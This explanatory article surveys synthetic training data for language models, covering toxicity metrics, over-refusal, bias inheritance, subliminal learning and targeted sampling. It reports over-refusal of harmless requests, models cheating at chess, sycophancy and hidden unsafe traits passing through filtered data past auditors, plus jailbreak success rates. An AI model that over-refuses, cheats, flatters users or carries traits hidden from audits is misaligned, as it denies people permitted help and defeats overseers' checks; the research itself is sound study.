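# Synthetic training data as a way to steer language models: reducing toxic output and covering more languages

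## What is synthetic training data, and how are toxicity and coverage measured?

Synthetic training data is text that a language model wrote or rewrote and that developers use to train a language model. It replaces, or more often supplements, text that people wrote. A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token according to those probabilities, and repeating. Its output depends heavily on its training text, so developers can try to change its behavior by changing that text. Two common aims are to make models less likely to produce abusive or dangerous output and to make them useful and safe in more languages.

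### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. A training program goes through a very large collection of documents and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, this stage gives a model its knowledge of language and facts and the beginnings of reasoning. Some developers split pretraining in two and call the later part mid-training.

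After pretraining alone, a model is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Post-training corrects this, and its core step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on a much smaller set of example prompts with good answers. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as relatively standardised, while developers still vary the steps around it.

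A common next step is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *WildTrace* (2026) describes each DPO training item as a prompt, a preferred answer and a less-preferred answer. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, so DPO can show a model what to avoid as well as what to imitate, while SFT can only do the latter. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training favours those that earn a high score.

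Synthetic text can be used as generated articles during pretraining, as model answers during SFT, or as either response in a DPO pair.

### Teacher and student

The model that generates the training text is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The two may be the same model. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, a study from the AI company Cohere and its research lab, write the student's objective in its simplest form as

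$$\arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat{y})\sim \hat{D}}\left[\log p_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $\hat{y}$ is the teacher's answer to it, $\hat{D}$ is the synthetic dataset of these pairs, and $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the teacher's answers as probable as possible on average.

For example, suppose the teacher's answer has three tokens, and the student assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.04, and its natural logarithm is about −3.2. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, the product rises to 0.28 and the logarithm to about −1.3, which means the student has moved closer to the teacher on this prompt.

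The student trains on the teacher's answer, including its tone and mistakes, as a substitute for an ideal answer that nobody has. The formula has no term for politeness, safety, or anything else a developer might care about, so any steering has to happen earlier, in the choice of which text goes into $\hat{D}$.

### Why datasets became something to shape

For most of the field's history that choice was narrow. Good labelled data was expensive to collect, so researchers took a dataset as given and tried to get more out of it. They removed weak examples, gave some examples more weight than others, changed the order of training examples, or made altered copies. Shimabucoro and colleagues describe this as treating datasets as "static instead of malleable", and note that all of these methods need the desired property to be in the data already. For example, filtering can't produce a calm reply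 to an abusive message if the dataset doesn't contain one.

Generating text with models at low cost removes that limit. Shimabucoro and colleagues had five different models answer each of 52,000 existing prompts, producing about 260,000 answers without human writers. In targeted sampling, a developer compares the answers to each prompt and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen property.

*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that most pipelines use a cruder two-step process, in which developers generate many prompts and answers and then filter out the poor ones. Developers discard most of what they generate, and few examine which characteristics of the remaining text improve the student model. A developer who selects text for a specific property has to define and measure that property, though the measures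 are imperfect.

### Toxicity scores and the worst of several completions

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or threatening. The standard one in research has been Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores texts from 0 to 1 and defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the kind that drives people out of a discussion. Shimabucoro and colleagues give an example of two completions of the same prompt. The one that threatened violence scored 0.93, and the one that spoke of needing help scored 0.10.

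Perspective scores are safer for comparing texts than as literal probabilities. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats them as probabilities, so a score of 0.93 would mean a 93% chance that the text is toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) disputes this reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, a mixture unlike real conversation. New comparisons will soon need another tool, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

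A model can produce endless different texts, so measuring its toxicity requires scoring many of them. Gehman and colleagues built a test for this called RealToxicityPrompts. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The model being tested completes each prompt 25 times, and the classifier scores every completion.

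Two summary figures come out of this. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the score of the worst completion for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one completion scores 0.5 or more. For a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$, with $K$ completions $c_{p,1},\dots,c_{p,K}$ of each prompt $p$ and a classifier $t$,

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\max_{i=1,\dots,K} t(c_{p,i})$$

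Here is the calculation with three invented prompts and four completions of each:

| Prompt | Scores of the four completions | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.05, 0.62, 0.20 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.08, 0.12, 0.03, 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15, 0.91, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.91 |

EMT is (0.62 + 0.30 + 0.91) / 3 = 0.61. Prompts A and C each have a completion at or above 0.5, so toxicity probability is 2/3, or about 0.67. The average of all twelve scores is 0.29, so an EMT of 0.61 does not mean that the typical output is toxic. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test of the same type, reports this average alongside the other two measures. EMT can also change while toxicity probability stays the same. If retraining removed the 0.91 completion and changed nothing else, the worst score for prompt C would be 0.55. EMT would fall to 0.49, but toxicity probability would still be 2/3 because 0.55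 is above 0.5.

Because EMT is based on the most toxic text in each set, it rises with the number of texts generated. When Gehman and colleagues let GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write without a prompt, its EMT was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. EMT also depends on the prompts. GPT-2 reached 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on harmless ones. Shimabucoro and colleagues used only 300 prompts, all with a toxicity score of at least 0.8, so the EMT of 71.7 (on a scale of 0 to 100) that they report for Meta's LLaMa2-7B before any retraining reflects its response to highly toxic prompts. PolygloToxicityPrompts uses 10 completions instead of 25. EMT figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the set-ups match, and a reduction within one study is usually more informative than the absolute level.

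RealToxicityPrompts also provides a baseline for the older approach of only filtering existing text. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 non-toxic documents from a web collection. This lowered EMT from 0.75 to 0.57 on toxic prompts and from 0.51 to 0.37 on harmless ones, but the model still produced at least one toxic completion for 59% of the toxic prompts.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

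Toxicity scores rate the wording of a text. Other tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests, which often include a trick meant to get past its safety training. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those requests that the model answers with harmful content. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,040 responses to one kind of attack on two Llama models. One of the researchers judged 48 of the responses harmful, which gives an ASR of 4.6%.

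Calculating an ASR is easy, but judging which responses count as successes is hard. Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic evaluators over the same responses. For the newer of the two models, the human labels gave an ASR of 5.0%, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Some of the spread came from errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned bombs, and some came from different definitions of success. A simple phrase matcher counts any reply without a stock refusal as a success, even an obvious joke in response to a request for fake news. Wan and colleagues required fake news to be plausibly harmful, but for hacking or weapons they counted any reply that supplied steps, whether or not the steps worked.

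A model could bring its ASR to zero by refusing everything. Measuring over-refusal, which is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, can reveal this. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2024) counts a refusal as over-refusal whenever a safe and plausible answer was possible. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, so a model that refuses 111 of 1,000 has a rate of 11.1%.

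Developers can infer very little about a model's safety from its refusal rate alone. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance, which is essentially the same measure as ASR. Some models fit a tradeoff between the two. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and gave unsafe answers to 29.7%. But Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both, and Airavata-7B, a model for Indian users, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones.

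Toxic wording and compliance with a harmful request can also occur without each other. A model can politely explain how to break into someone's computer, or swear at the user while refusing to help. Wan and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier over their 1,040 responses, and it flagged three, none of them among the 48 harmful ones. A model can improve on one measure without improving on the other, so a lower EMT is not evidence that it has become harder to misuse.

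A lower EMT may not show that the model has learned to write more politely, because refusing to continue a text can also lower the score. Shimabucoro and colleagues give two examples of completions before and after training against toxicity. In one, the trained model declines to continue the text, and the score drops from 0.43 to 0.11.

### Lexical diversity

Selecting text for one property can make it worse in others, such as variety. Lexical diversity is how varied a text's vocabulary is. The simplest measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words, but this ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat. The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) avoids this problem by measuring how long a run of words lasts before the ratio falls to a fixed level, which *PSI-Bench* (2026) gives as 0.72. *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (McCarthy and Jarvis, 2010)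 compares MTLD with its main alternatives.

In a text that begins "the cat saw the dog and the", five of the first six words are different, a ratio of 0.83. The seventh word is another "the", which lowers the ratio to 5/7, or 0.71, and ends the run. A new count starts with the next word. A program goes through the whole text this way once forwards and once backwards, divides the number of words by the number of runs each time, and averages the two results. A 200-word text with four runs forwards and five backwards scores (50 + 40) / 2 = 45.

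In the tests by Shimabucoro and colleagues, LLaMa2-7B started with an MTLD score of 56.4, which means its text ran for about 56 words on average before the vocabulary became too repetitive. MTLD measures each text separately, so a thousand answers with rich vocabulary and nearly the same content would all score well.

### What coverage can mean

Researchers use the word "coverage" for several things. Havrilla and colleagues use it informally for the diversity of a dataset, meaning how much of the range of possible topics, tasks and styles its examples include. Coverage also includes dialects, and filtering out text flagged as toxic can improve a dataset's toxicity score while making it represent fewer people. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective API over-flags African-American English and writing by LGBTQ people, so a developer who deletes whatever it flags also deletes a disproportionate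 share of those groups' text.

Language coverage means which languages a model serves and how well. Low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, are the difficult cases. A model can write a language passably and still be less safe in it than in others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, sent the same set of harmful requests to the model Qwen3-8B in several languages and measured an ASR of 9.2% in Chinese and 27.6% in Nepali. Toxicity measurement is also limited by language. Perspective API handles 18 languages, so developers can select text by its score only in those.

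Safety examples and the tools that check the results cover some kinds of harm and miss others. OpenAI's moderation service has no category for misinformation. It missed 35 of the 48 harmful responses in a comparison by Wan and colleagues, and 23 of those 35 were answers to requests for misinformation. Coverage also varies by the group targeted. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models tend to be strict about prompts involving prominent racial and religious groups, but let through attacks on people with disabilities more easily. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The highest rate of unsafe answers for any group in their audit was 9.0%, from Airavata on prompts about people with mental disabilities.

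## What does a model pick up from text written by another model?

A model trained on another model's answers can change in ways nobody intended. Shimabucoro and colleagues call this passive inheritance, and they measured it before they tried to steer a model.

Two teacher models, LLaMa2-7B and Mistral's larger Mixtral-8x7B, each answered the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. These prompts were not chosen to draw out insults, stereotypes or long answers. Three student models (the same two and LLaMa2-13B) were each trained separately on each teacher's answers, which makes six pairings. The toxicity figures below were measured on the 300 highly toxic test prompts described earlier, and the answer lengths on 100 ordinary instructions.

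| Student | Teacher | EMT, before → after | Toxicity probability, before → after | Mean length in tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | LLaMa2-7B | 71.7 → 64.4 | 79.7% → 69.0% | 197 → 191 |
| LLaMa2-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | 71.7 → 77.2 | 79.7% → 88.7% | 197 → 330 |
| LLaMa2-13B | LLaMa2-7B | 64.2 → 79.7 | 72.3% → 91.7% | 199 → 257 |
| LLaMa2-13B | Mixtral-8x7B | 64.2 → 80.5 | 72.3% → 93.3% | 199 → 285 |
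| Mixtral-8x7B | LLaMa2-7B | 65.2 → 86.5 | 69.7% → 99.3% | 148 → 346 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mixtral-8x7B | 65.2 → 71.1 | 69.7% → 80.7% | 148 → 134 |

Toxicity rose in five of the six pairings, by at least 8% of its starting value. It rose most when Mixtral was trained on LLaMa2-7B's answers. Mixtral's EMT rose by about a third, and the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic completion went from 70% to 99%, which the paper reports as an increase of "up to 40%". Mixtral's answers also more than doubled in length. The paper's text reports that LLaMa2-7B's answers doubled in length too after training on Mixtral's, but the increase in its figures is 68%.

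Social bias moved less predictably. One of the tests, BBQ, uses questions that can't be answered from the information given and scores how much the answers rely on stereotypes, with 0 meaning not at all. LLaMa2-13B's score for disability rose from 7.71 to 13.88 after it trained on LLaMa2-7B's answers. But Mixtral's total across six categories fell by 36% after it trained on the same answers, even though that pairing had the largest rise in toxicity, so tracking only one of the two measures would have misled a developer about the other.

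Ordinary benchmarks can miss these changes. After LLaMa2-13B was trained on Mixtral's answers, its average score on seven reasoning tests rose from 62.9 to 63.5, while its toxicity probability rose by 21 percentage points.

Training also changed how the students judged other models' writing. Developers often use a language model as a judge by showing it two answers and recording which one it picks. After training on LLaMa2-7B's answers, Mixtral picked answers from LLaMa2-based models 4.4 percentage points more often, and its agreement with human judges fell from 67% to 57%. After training on Mixtral's answers, LLaMa2-7B picked answers from Mixtral-based models more often, and its agreement with human judges rose from 52% to 56%. It also picked the longer answer more often. As judges, both students moved closer to their teachers, but a student's base model still mattered more than whose answers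 it had trained on.

### Why the student does not simply move toward its teacher

The students' toxicity did not drift toward the teacher's in the same way. Training Mixtral on LLaMa2-7B's answers raised its EMT from 65 to 87, although LLaMa2-7B's own EMT was 72. LLaMa2-13B's disability score nearly doubled after training on answers from a teacher with a lower score than its own (5.66). LLaMa2-7B's answers became much longer after training with a teacher that wrote shorter answers on the same test.

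Part of the reason is that the training objective rewards the student only for matching the teacher on the training prompts. Alpaca's instructions look nothing like the abusive half-sentences in the toxicity test, so the student's response to those half-sentences is a side effect of parameter changes that training made for other purposes. The size and direction of the side effect depend on the student's starting parameters as well as on the teacher's text.

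Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest a more specific cause, that fine-tuning may make models forget some of their safety training. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that models became more harmful after fine-tuning even on ordinary helpful data such as Alpaca. Forgetting would explain why Mixtral became more toxic even when it trained on its own answers. It doesn't fit LLaMa2-7B, which became less toxic when it trained on its own answers. Nor does it explain why Mixtral's EMT rose more than three times as much on LLaMa2-7B's answers as on its own, so the source of the text must matter too. A run on human-written answers to the same prompts would help separate the two causes, but the six pairings don't include one.

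After seeing how large these unplanned shifts were, the group asked whether developers could produce shifts on purpose by choosing which answers the student model is trained on.

### Bias inheritance

A model that helps to write its own training data may reinforce its own stereotypes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, tested this in a study that appeared at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They mixed real data $D_0$ with text $D_a$ that the model had written itself, fine-tuned the model on the mixture $D$, and varied the bias ratio

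$$\gamma = \frac{|D_a|}{|D|}$$

over 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. The main model was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training sets were small, with 3,600 examples for gender and 2,833 for culture.

The researchers deliberately used prompts to put bias into the generated text. Contextual prompts did this with background information about a person, and contrastive prompts with a direct comparison between groups. Both kinds of bias could concern a single attribute, concern several at once, or stay implicit, for example by giving only a name, which makes six types in total. For gender, the researchers added a neutral version with no gender cues in the prompt.

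Adding the generated text made the model better at identifying a man's profession from his biography and worse at identifying a woman's, for every type of bias and at every ratio. The model also recommended higher salaries for both sexes, but the increase was usually larger for men. In the tests on culture, accuracy fell even at small ratios on tasks closely tied to bias, such as detecting misogyny, but improved at ratios of 10 and 20% on less closely related tasks. The model's stories about Arab characters contained more negative adjectives at ratios of 20 and 50%, while its stories about Spanish characters contained fewer.

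The neutral version is the closest to what a developer would do in practice, and its results are the hardest to predict from the data. Without gender cues, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most professions, including software engineering. Yet this version produced the largest disparities in the hiring test, where the model tended to favor Spanish men over Spanish women and selected fewer Arab candidates. When Li and colleagues repeated the cycle of generating and training, with synthetic text making up half of each round's data, the salary gap widened from round to round, and the biography classifier eventually became less accurate for men as well.

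A larger run with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the opposite result. It used 89,600 biographies, half of them replaced with biased synthetic ones, and afterwards the model recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women. The researchers guess that the model's earlier training on fairness made it react against the bias. Whatever the cause, the reversal means that a developer can't infer even the direction of the change in the student from the bias measured in the data.

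They also tried three remedies:

- Putting a warning in front of each generated text that it may contain bias. This worked best for gender bias and for classification.
- Masking words that name a group. This helped most at a ratio of 5%, and less at higher ratios, where more of the bias was in subtler cues.
- Adding a penalty during training for the distance between real and generated text, measured on the model's internal representation of each. This did well on broad tasks such as classification and at low ratios.

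None of the three worked in every case, and each needs a known bias, a list of words, or a measurable difference from real text to act on.

### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass from teacher to student through data in which a reader would find no sign of them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 under the name subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment, which goes as follows:

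1. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which tells it that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short sequences of numbers.
3. A program discards every output that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A student that starts from the same base model trains on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt.

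Researchers then ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings and count how often it names the teacher's favorite. Feng and colleagues' strongest result for a teacher told to love cats came from a student that named cats 87% of the time after training on 25,800 number sequences. Students may also mention the animal unprompted, for example when asked for a short story.

A favorite animal is a harmless trait that is easy to bring out with a prompt, so it was unclear whether a model could pass on anything more substantial this way. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original study, tested a skill instead. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated Alpaca instructions, and removed every example that mentioned counting letters or spelling. Training a student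 on the remaining examples raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. When the researchers changed which parts of both models they trained, the student reached 59.8%. A control student, trained on the unmodified model's answers to the same 11,000 prompts, stayed at 26.6%. Shimabucoro and colleagues used the same kind of prompt, but here the two sets of answers differed only in whether the teacher had also learned to count letters.

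Students can also pick up conditional behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that saw only the teacher's number sequences replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none with a man's name. In a chess environment where a model could win only by cheating, students trained on a cheating teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the model without that training. The students never matched their teachers, though, and some of these results required more than the teacher's text. For the hardest skill, predicting the output of a random mathematical function, students learned only the answer format from the text. They learned part of the function only when they trained on the probabilities the teacher assigned to words.

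### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about why this happens. As *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) summarizes it, if the two models start with the same parameters, training the student on anything the teacher produced can't move it away from the teacher. Each small step moves the student's parameters either closer to the teacher's or at right angles to that direction, which leaves the distance about the same.

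The core of the argument takes a few lines in a simplified case. Let both models start from parameters $\theta_0$, and suppose earlier training moved the teacher by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For an input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's output on $x$ changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student trains to shrink the square of that difference, its first step $\Delta_S$ is proportional to $J^{\top}J\Delta_T$. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's earlier one is therefore

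$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S \;\propto\; \Delta_T^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T \;=\; \lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step can't lead away from the teacher. The result holds for any $x$, whether it is a question about owls, a list of numbers or random noise. It requires both models to have the same $J$, which is why the shared start matters. If their parameters differ, so do their matrices, and the product is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

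Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, show the effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that have no meaning. A teacher network learned to read digits. A student network then learned to copy the teacher's three spare outputs, using only images of random noise. Afterwards, the student read digits with 54.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

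The theorem covers only small training steps, and they also found conditions under which the effect disappears. When the teacher trained with a learning rate about thirty times higher, it still classified 94.8% of digits correctly, but the student's accuracy fell to chance because the teacher had moved too far from their shared starting point. Combining several teachers with different starting points also eliminated the effect. These thresholds come from one small network, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers in a language model.

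The theorem has little bearing on the toxicity results of Shimabucoro and colleagues. Four of their six pairings used different models as teacher and student, so the guarantee doesn't apply. In the other two, the teacher was an unmodified copy of the student, so $\Delta_T$ was zero and there was no hidden difference to pass on. Passive inheritance and subliminal learning are probably mostly separate effects, and a developer can encounter either without the other.

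### How robust is the effect?

Researchers have disputed for most of 2026 whether subliminal learning would matter outside these experiments. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. LoRA is popular because it takes little compute. The add-on's rank sets how many independent directions of change it allows. In their experiments, the transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters.

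Feng and colleagues traced the peak to Nief and colleagues' use of one learning rate for every rank, when low ranks need a higher one. After they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1, where it reached 87%, and declined steadily as the rank increased. Training all the parameters on the same 25,800 sequences gave 3%, but training them on 500,000 sequences also transferred the preference strongly. LoRA is therefore not necessary for transfer, although it reduces the amount of data needed. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found stronger transfer with more teacher data, in models that process images as well as text.

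Nief and colleagues' second objection still stands. They found that the trait often appears only when the student runs under the system prompt it was trained with. One student was trained to prefer wolves under the default system prompt of its model, Qwen. It named wolves in 50% of answers under that prompt and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the training prompt, so their results don't show how often the trait would appear without that prompt. Nief and colleagues also found no transfer in Llama 3.1. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard set-up passed on a simple preference in only one of four models and failed to pass on opinions that take a whole phrase to state.

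Transfer between different base models is weaker still, according to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). The clearest apparent exception is an experiment called phantom transfer. A teacher model is told to favor a target, such as the United Kingdom, while answering ordinary instructions. A language model that knows the target then removes every answer in which it detects a hint of it. Students built on other models still pick up the preference from the remaining answers. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found faint traces of the preference in the wording, which people and language models can often spot by reading the data. In that case, the filter had missed a signal in the meaning of the text.

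### What selection can carry

The developer in these experiments filters text that a biased teacher wrote. In targeted sampling the developer chooses among several candidates, and the choice can itself carry a trait. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an unbiased student write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the same model, acting as judge, had a system prompt about loving a certain animal. For each sequence $c$ they computed

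$$\Delta s(c) = \log p(c \mid \text{animal prompt}) - \log p(c \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

and labelled the highest-scoring sequence as preferred and the lowest as rejected. DPO on these pairs raised the student's preference for the animal, and swapping the labels lowered it. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas. Since the student had written every sequence itself, the preference could only have come in through the choice.

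The same approach works on text that already exists. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers used a score of this type to pick 25,000 answer pairs from the 740,000 in a public dataset. Training on those pairs made models more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. These effects also appeared in students other than the model that did the scoring.

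Both teams designed their scores to pass on a trait, and neither showed that a toxicity classifier does so by accident. The more ordinary risk is that filtering with a classifier carries its known errors into the training data. Perspective API, for example, over-flags African-American English, so filtering with it could remove too much harmless text in that dialect, even though every answer that remains can look fine.

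Reading the selected answers one at a time would not reveal this, because the pattern is in which answers are missing. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises the same possibility for filtered records of AI agents at work, where an auditor could approve every record and still miss a signal that is present only in the collection as a whole.

Selecting on visible text therefore controls the property that the scorer measures, and does not control what else the student learns. Choosing a teacher from a different model family is a partial safeguard, because hidden traits transfer only weakly between families. But the three largest rises in toxicity that Shimabucoro and colleagues measured all came from pairs of different models, so a developer still has to test the trained student on other properties besides the one used for selection.

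## How does targeted sampling work?

Targeted sampling adds one step, selection, between the teacher and the student. The training itself is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### The procedure

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Draw $k$ candidate answers to each prompt, from one teacher or from several.
3. Score every candidate with a function $f$, which takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns a number.
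4. Keep the best-scoring candidate for each prompt and discard the rest.
5. Fine-tune the student on the prompts and the answers that remain.

If $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of $k$ candidates for prompt $x$, the selection rule is

$$\hat{y}^{*}(x)=\arg\max_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}(x)} f(x,y')$$

For a property that the developer wants less of, such as toxicity, the rule takes the minimum instead.

Shimabucoro and colleagues, who call this kind of steering active inheritance, used about 51,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts in their toxicity experiments. About 11,000 had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, and the other 40,000 scored lower. The researchers kept the toxic share to about a fifth because training mostly on toxic prompts might have damaged the students' general abilities. For each opening, they chose from either one answer from each of five models or ten answers from a single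 model. The second approach requires generating and scoring about 510,000 texts to keep 51,000. Fine-tuning took much less compute, with one pass over the data using a LoRA add-on, on one data-center GPU for models of up to 13 billion parameters and two for Mixtral.

### Why almost any score and any teacher will do

A training program improves a model by calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the objective. It can't do this for a toxicity score that an online service returns. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the generated text unchanged, and when a word does change, the score jumps. The service also returns only the score, without its derivatives.

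Targeted sampling works even if the scoring function $f$ has no derivative, because the scoring is finished before training begins. The training program needs derivatives only of the log-probability of the chosen answer, which it can always calculate from the student. So $f$ can be a word count, a measure of vocabulary, a classifier on someone else's server, or a person's rating.

Selection depends only on the order of the toxicity scores, so squaring every score would select the same candidates. The classifier has to rank the candidates for a given prompt correctly, but the dispute over whether Perspective scores are literal probabilities doesn't matter at this step.

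Closed models can also serve as teachers, because the student needs only the teacher's text, not its parameters or the probabilities it assigned to each word. Shimabucoro and colleagues used five teachers, including Command-R+, a Cohere model with 103 billion parameters that they accessed through an online interface. Cohere's terms forbid customers to train other models on its output, so the researchers needed special permission.

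### A worked example

The toxicity scores here are invented, with four candidates for each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Scores of the four candidates | Kept | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a question about gardening | 0.04, 0.02, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| B: a rude complaint | 0.35, 0.12, 0.48, 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| C: an abusive half-sentence | 0.81, 0.64, 0.93, 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

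The kept answers average 0.24, while answers picked at random would average 0.36. Selection made almost no difference for prompt A, where every candidate was harmless. It helped for prompt C, but the student will still train on an answer that counts as toxic.

Selecting the best answers overall, instead of the best for each prompt, can avoid this but may drop the difficult prompts. Lambert describes both rules in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. In the example, the three lowest scores overall are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, all for answers to prompt A. A dataset of these answers would be very clean, but it would contain no example of how to respond to abuse. Selecting per prompt keeps the difficult prompts in the data, along with some bad answers.

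A developer also needs a control, a second student trained on answers picked at random from the same pool, to separate the effect of selection from that of fine-tuning on new text. In one run, Shimabucoro and colleagues selected the longest of five teachers' answers, and LLaMa2-7B's average answer grew from 196 tokens to 326. The control reached 344, so the increase is not evidence that selection worked. When they selected for varied vocabulary from a single teacher's answers, the MTLD score rose from 56.4 to 72.9, compared with 63.1 for the control. Selection therefore accounts for about 60% of that gain.

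### What the pool allows

The developer can select only from answers that the teachers generated. Suppose that each candidate for a prompt is toxic with probability $p$, independently of the others. The developer ends up with a toxic answer only if all $k$ candidates are toxic, which has probability $p^k$.

| Chance that one candidate is toxic | All toxic, $k=5$ | All toxic, $k=10$ | All toxic, $k=25$ |
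|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 2.8% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 7.2% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 78% |

With ten candidates, a prompt that draws toxic answers half the time ($p = 0.5$) almost always yields a clean one, but when $p = 0.9$, all ten are toxic about 35% of the time. To get that failure rate below 5%, the developer needs 29 candidates when $p = 0.9$ and 299 when $p = 0.99$.

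A teacher's average toxicity understates how often sampling fails. Suppose the probability $p$ that a candidate is toxic is 0.1 for half the prompts and 0.9 for the other half. The average is 0.5, which suggests that all ten candidates will be toxic for only 0.1% of prompts. The real figure is about 17%, and nearly all the failures come from the difficult half, which contains the prompts that a safety developer cares about most.

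Real candidates are also rarely independent. Shimabucoro and colleagues produced their ten single-teacher candidates with beam search, which extends several partial answers at once, keeps the most probable ones, and often returns near-copies that differ in a few words. If all ten were identical, the chance of failure would be $p$ rather than $p^{10}$, so the table is optimistic for such a pool. Drawing each answer separately, with some randomness in word choice, brings the candidates closer to independence.

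Using several teachers helps when they fail on different prompts. If a teacher has $p = 0.9$ on a prompt, all five draws from it fail 59% of the time. Replacing one of those draws with one from a teacher that is toxic on that prompt only 20% of the time lowers this to 13%. The extra teacher need not be the best overall or, at least for some properties, a large model. A student trained on answers selected for vocabulary reached an MTLD score of 72.9 when the candidates came from LLaMa2-7B and 72.7 when they came from Command-R+, which is about fifteen times larger.

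Sampling more candidates doesn't always help. In the same study, the researchers trained LLaMa2-7B using pools of 5, 10 and 25 answers per prompt from the five teachers. As expected, the gain in vocabulary grew with the pool. The gain in length was smaller with the larger pools, and the paper doesn't explain why.

### How far selection can move the data

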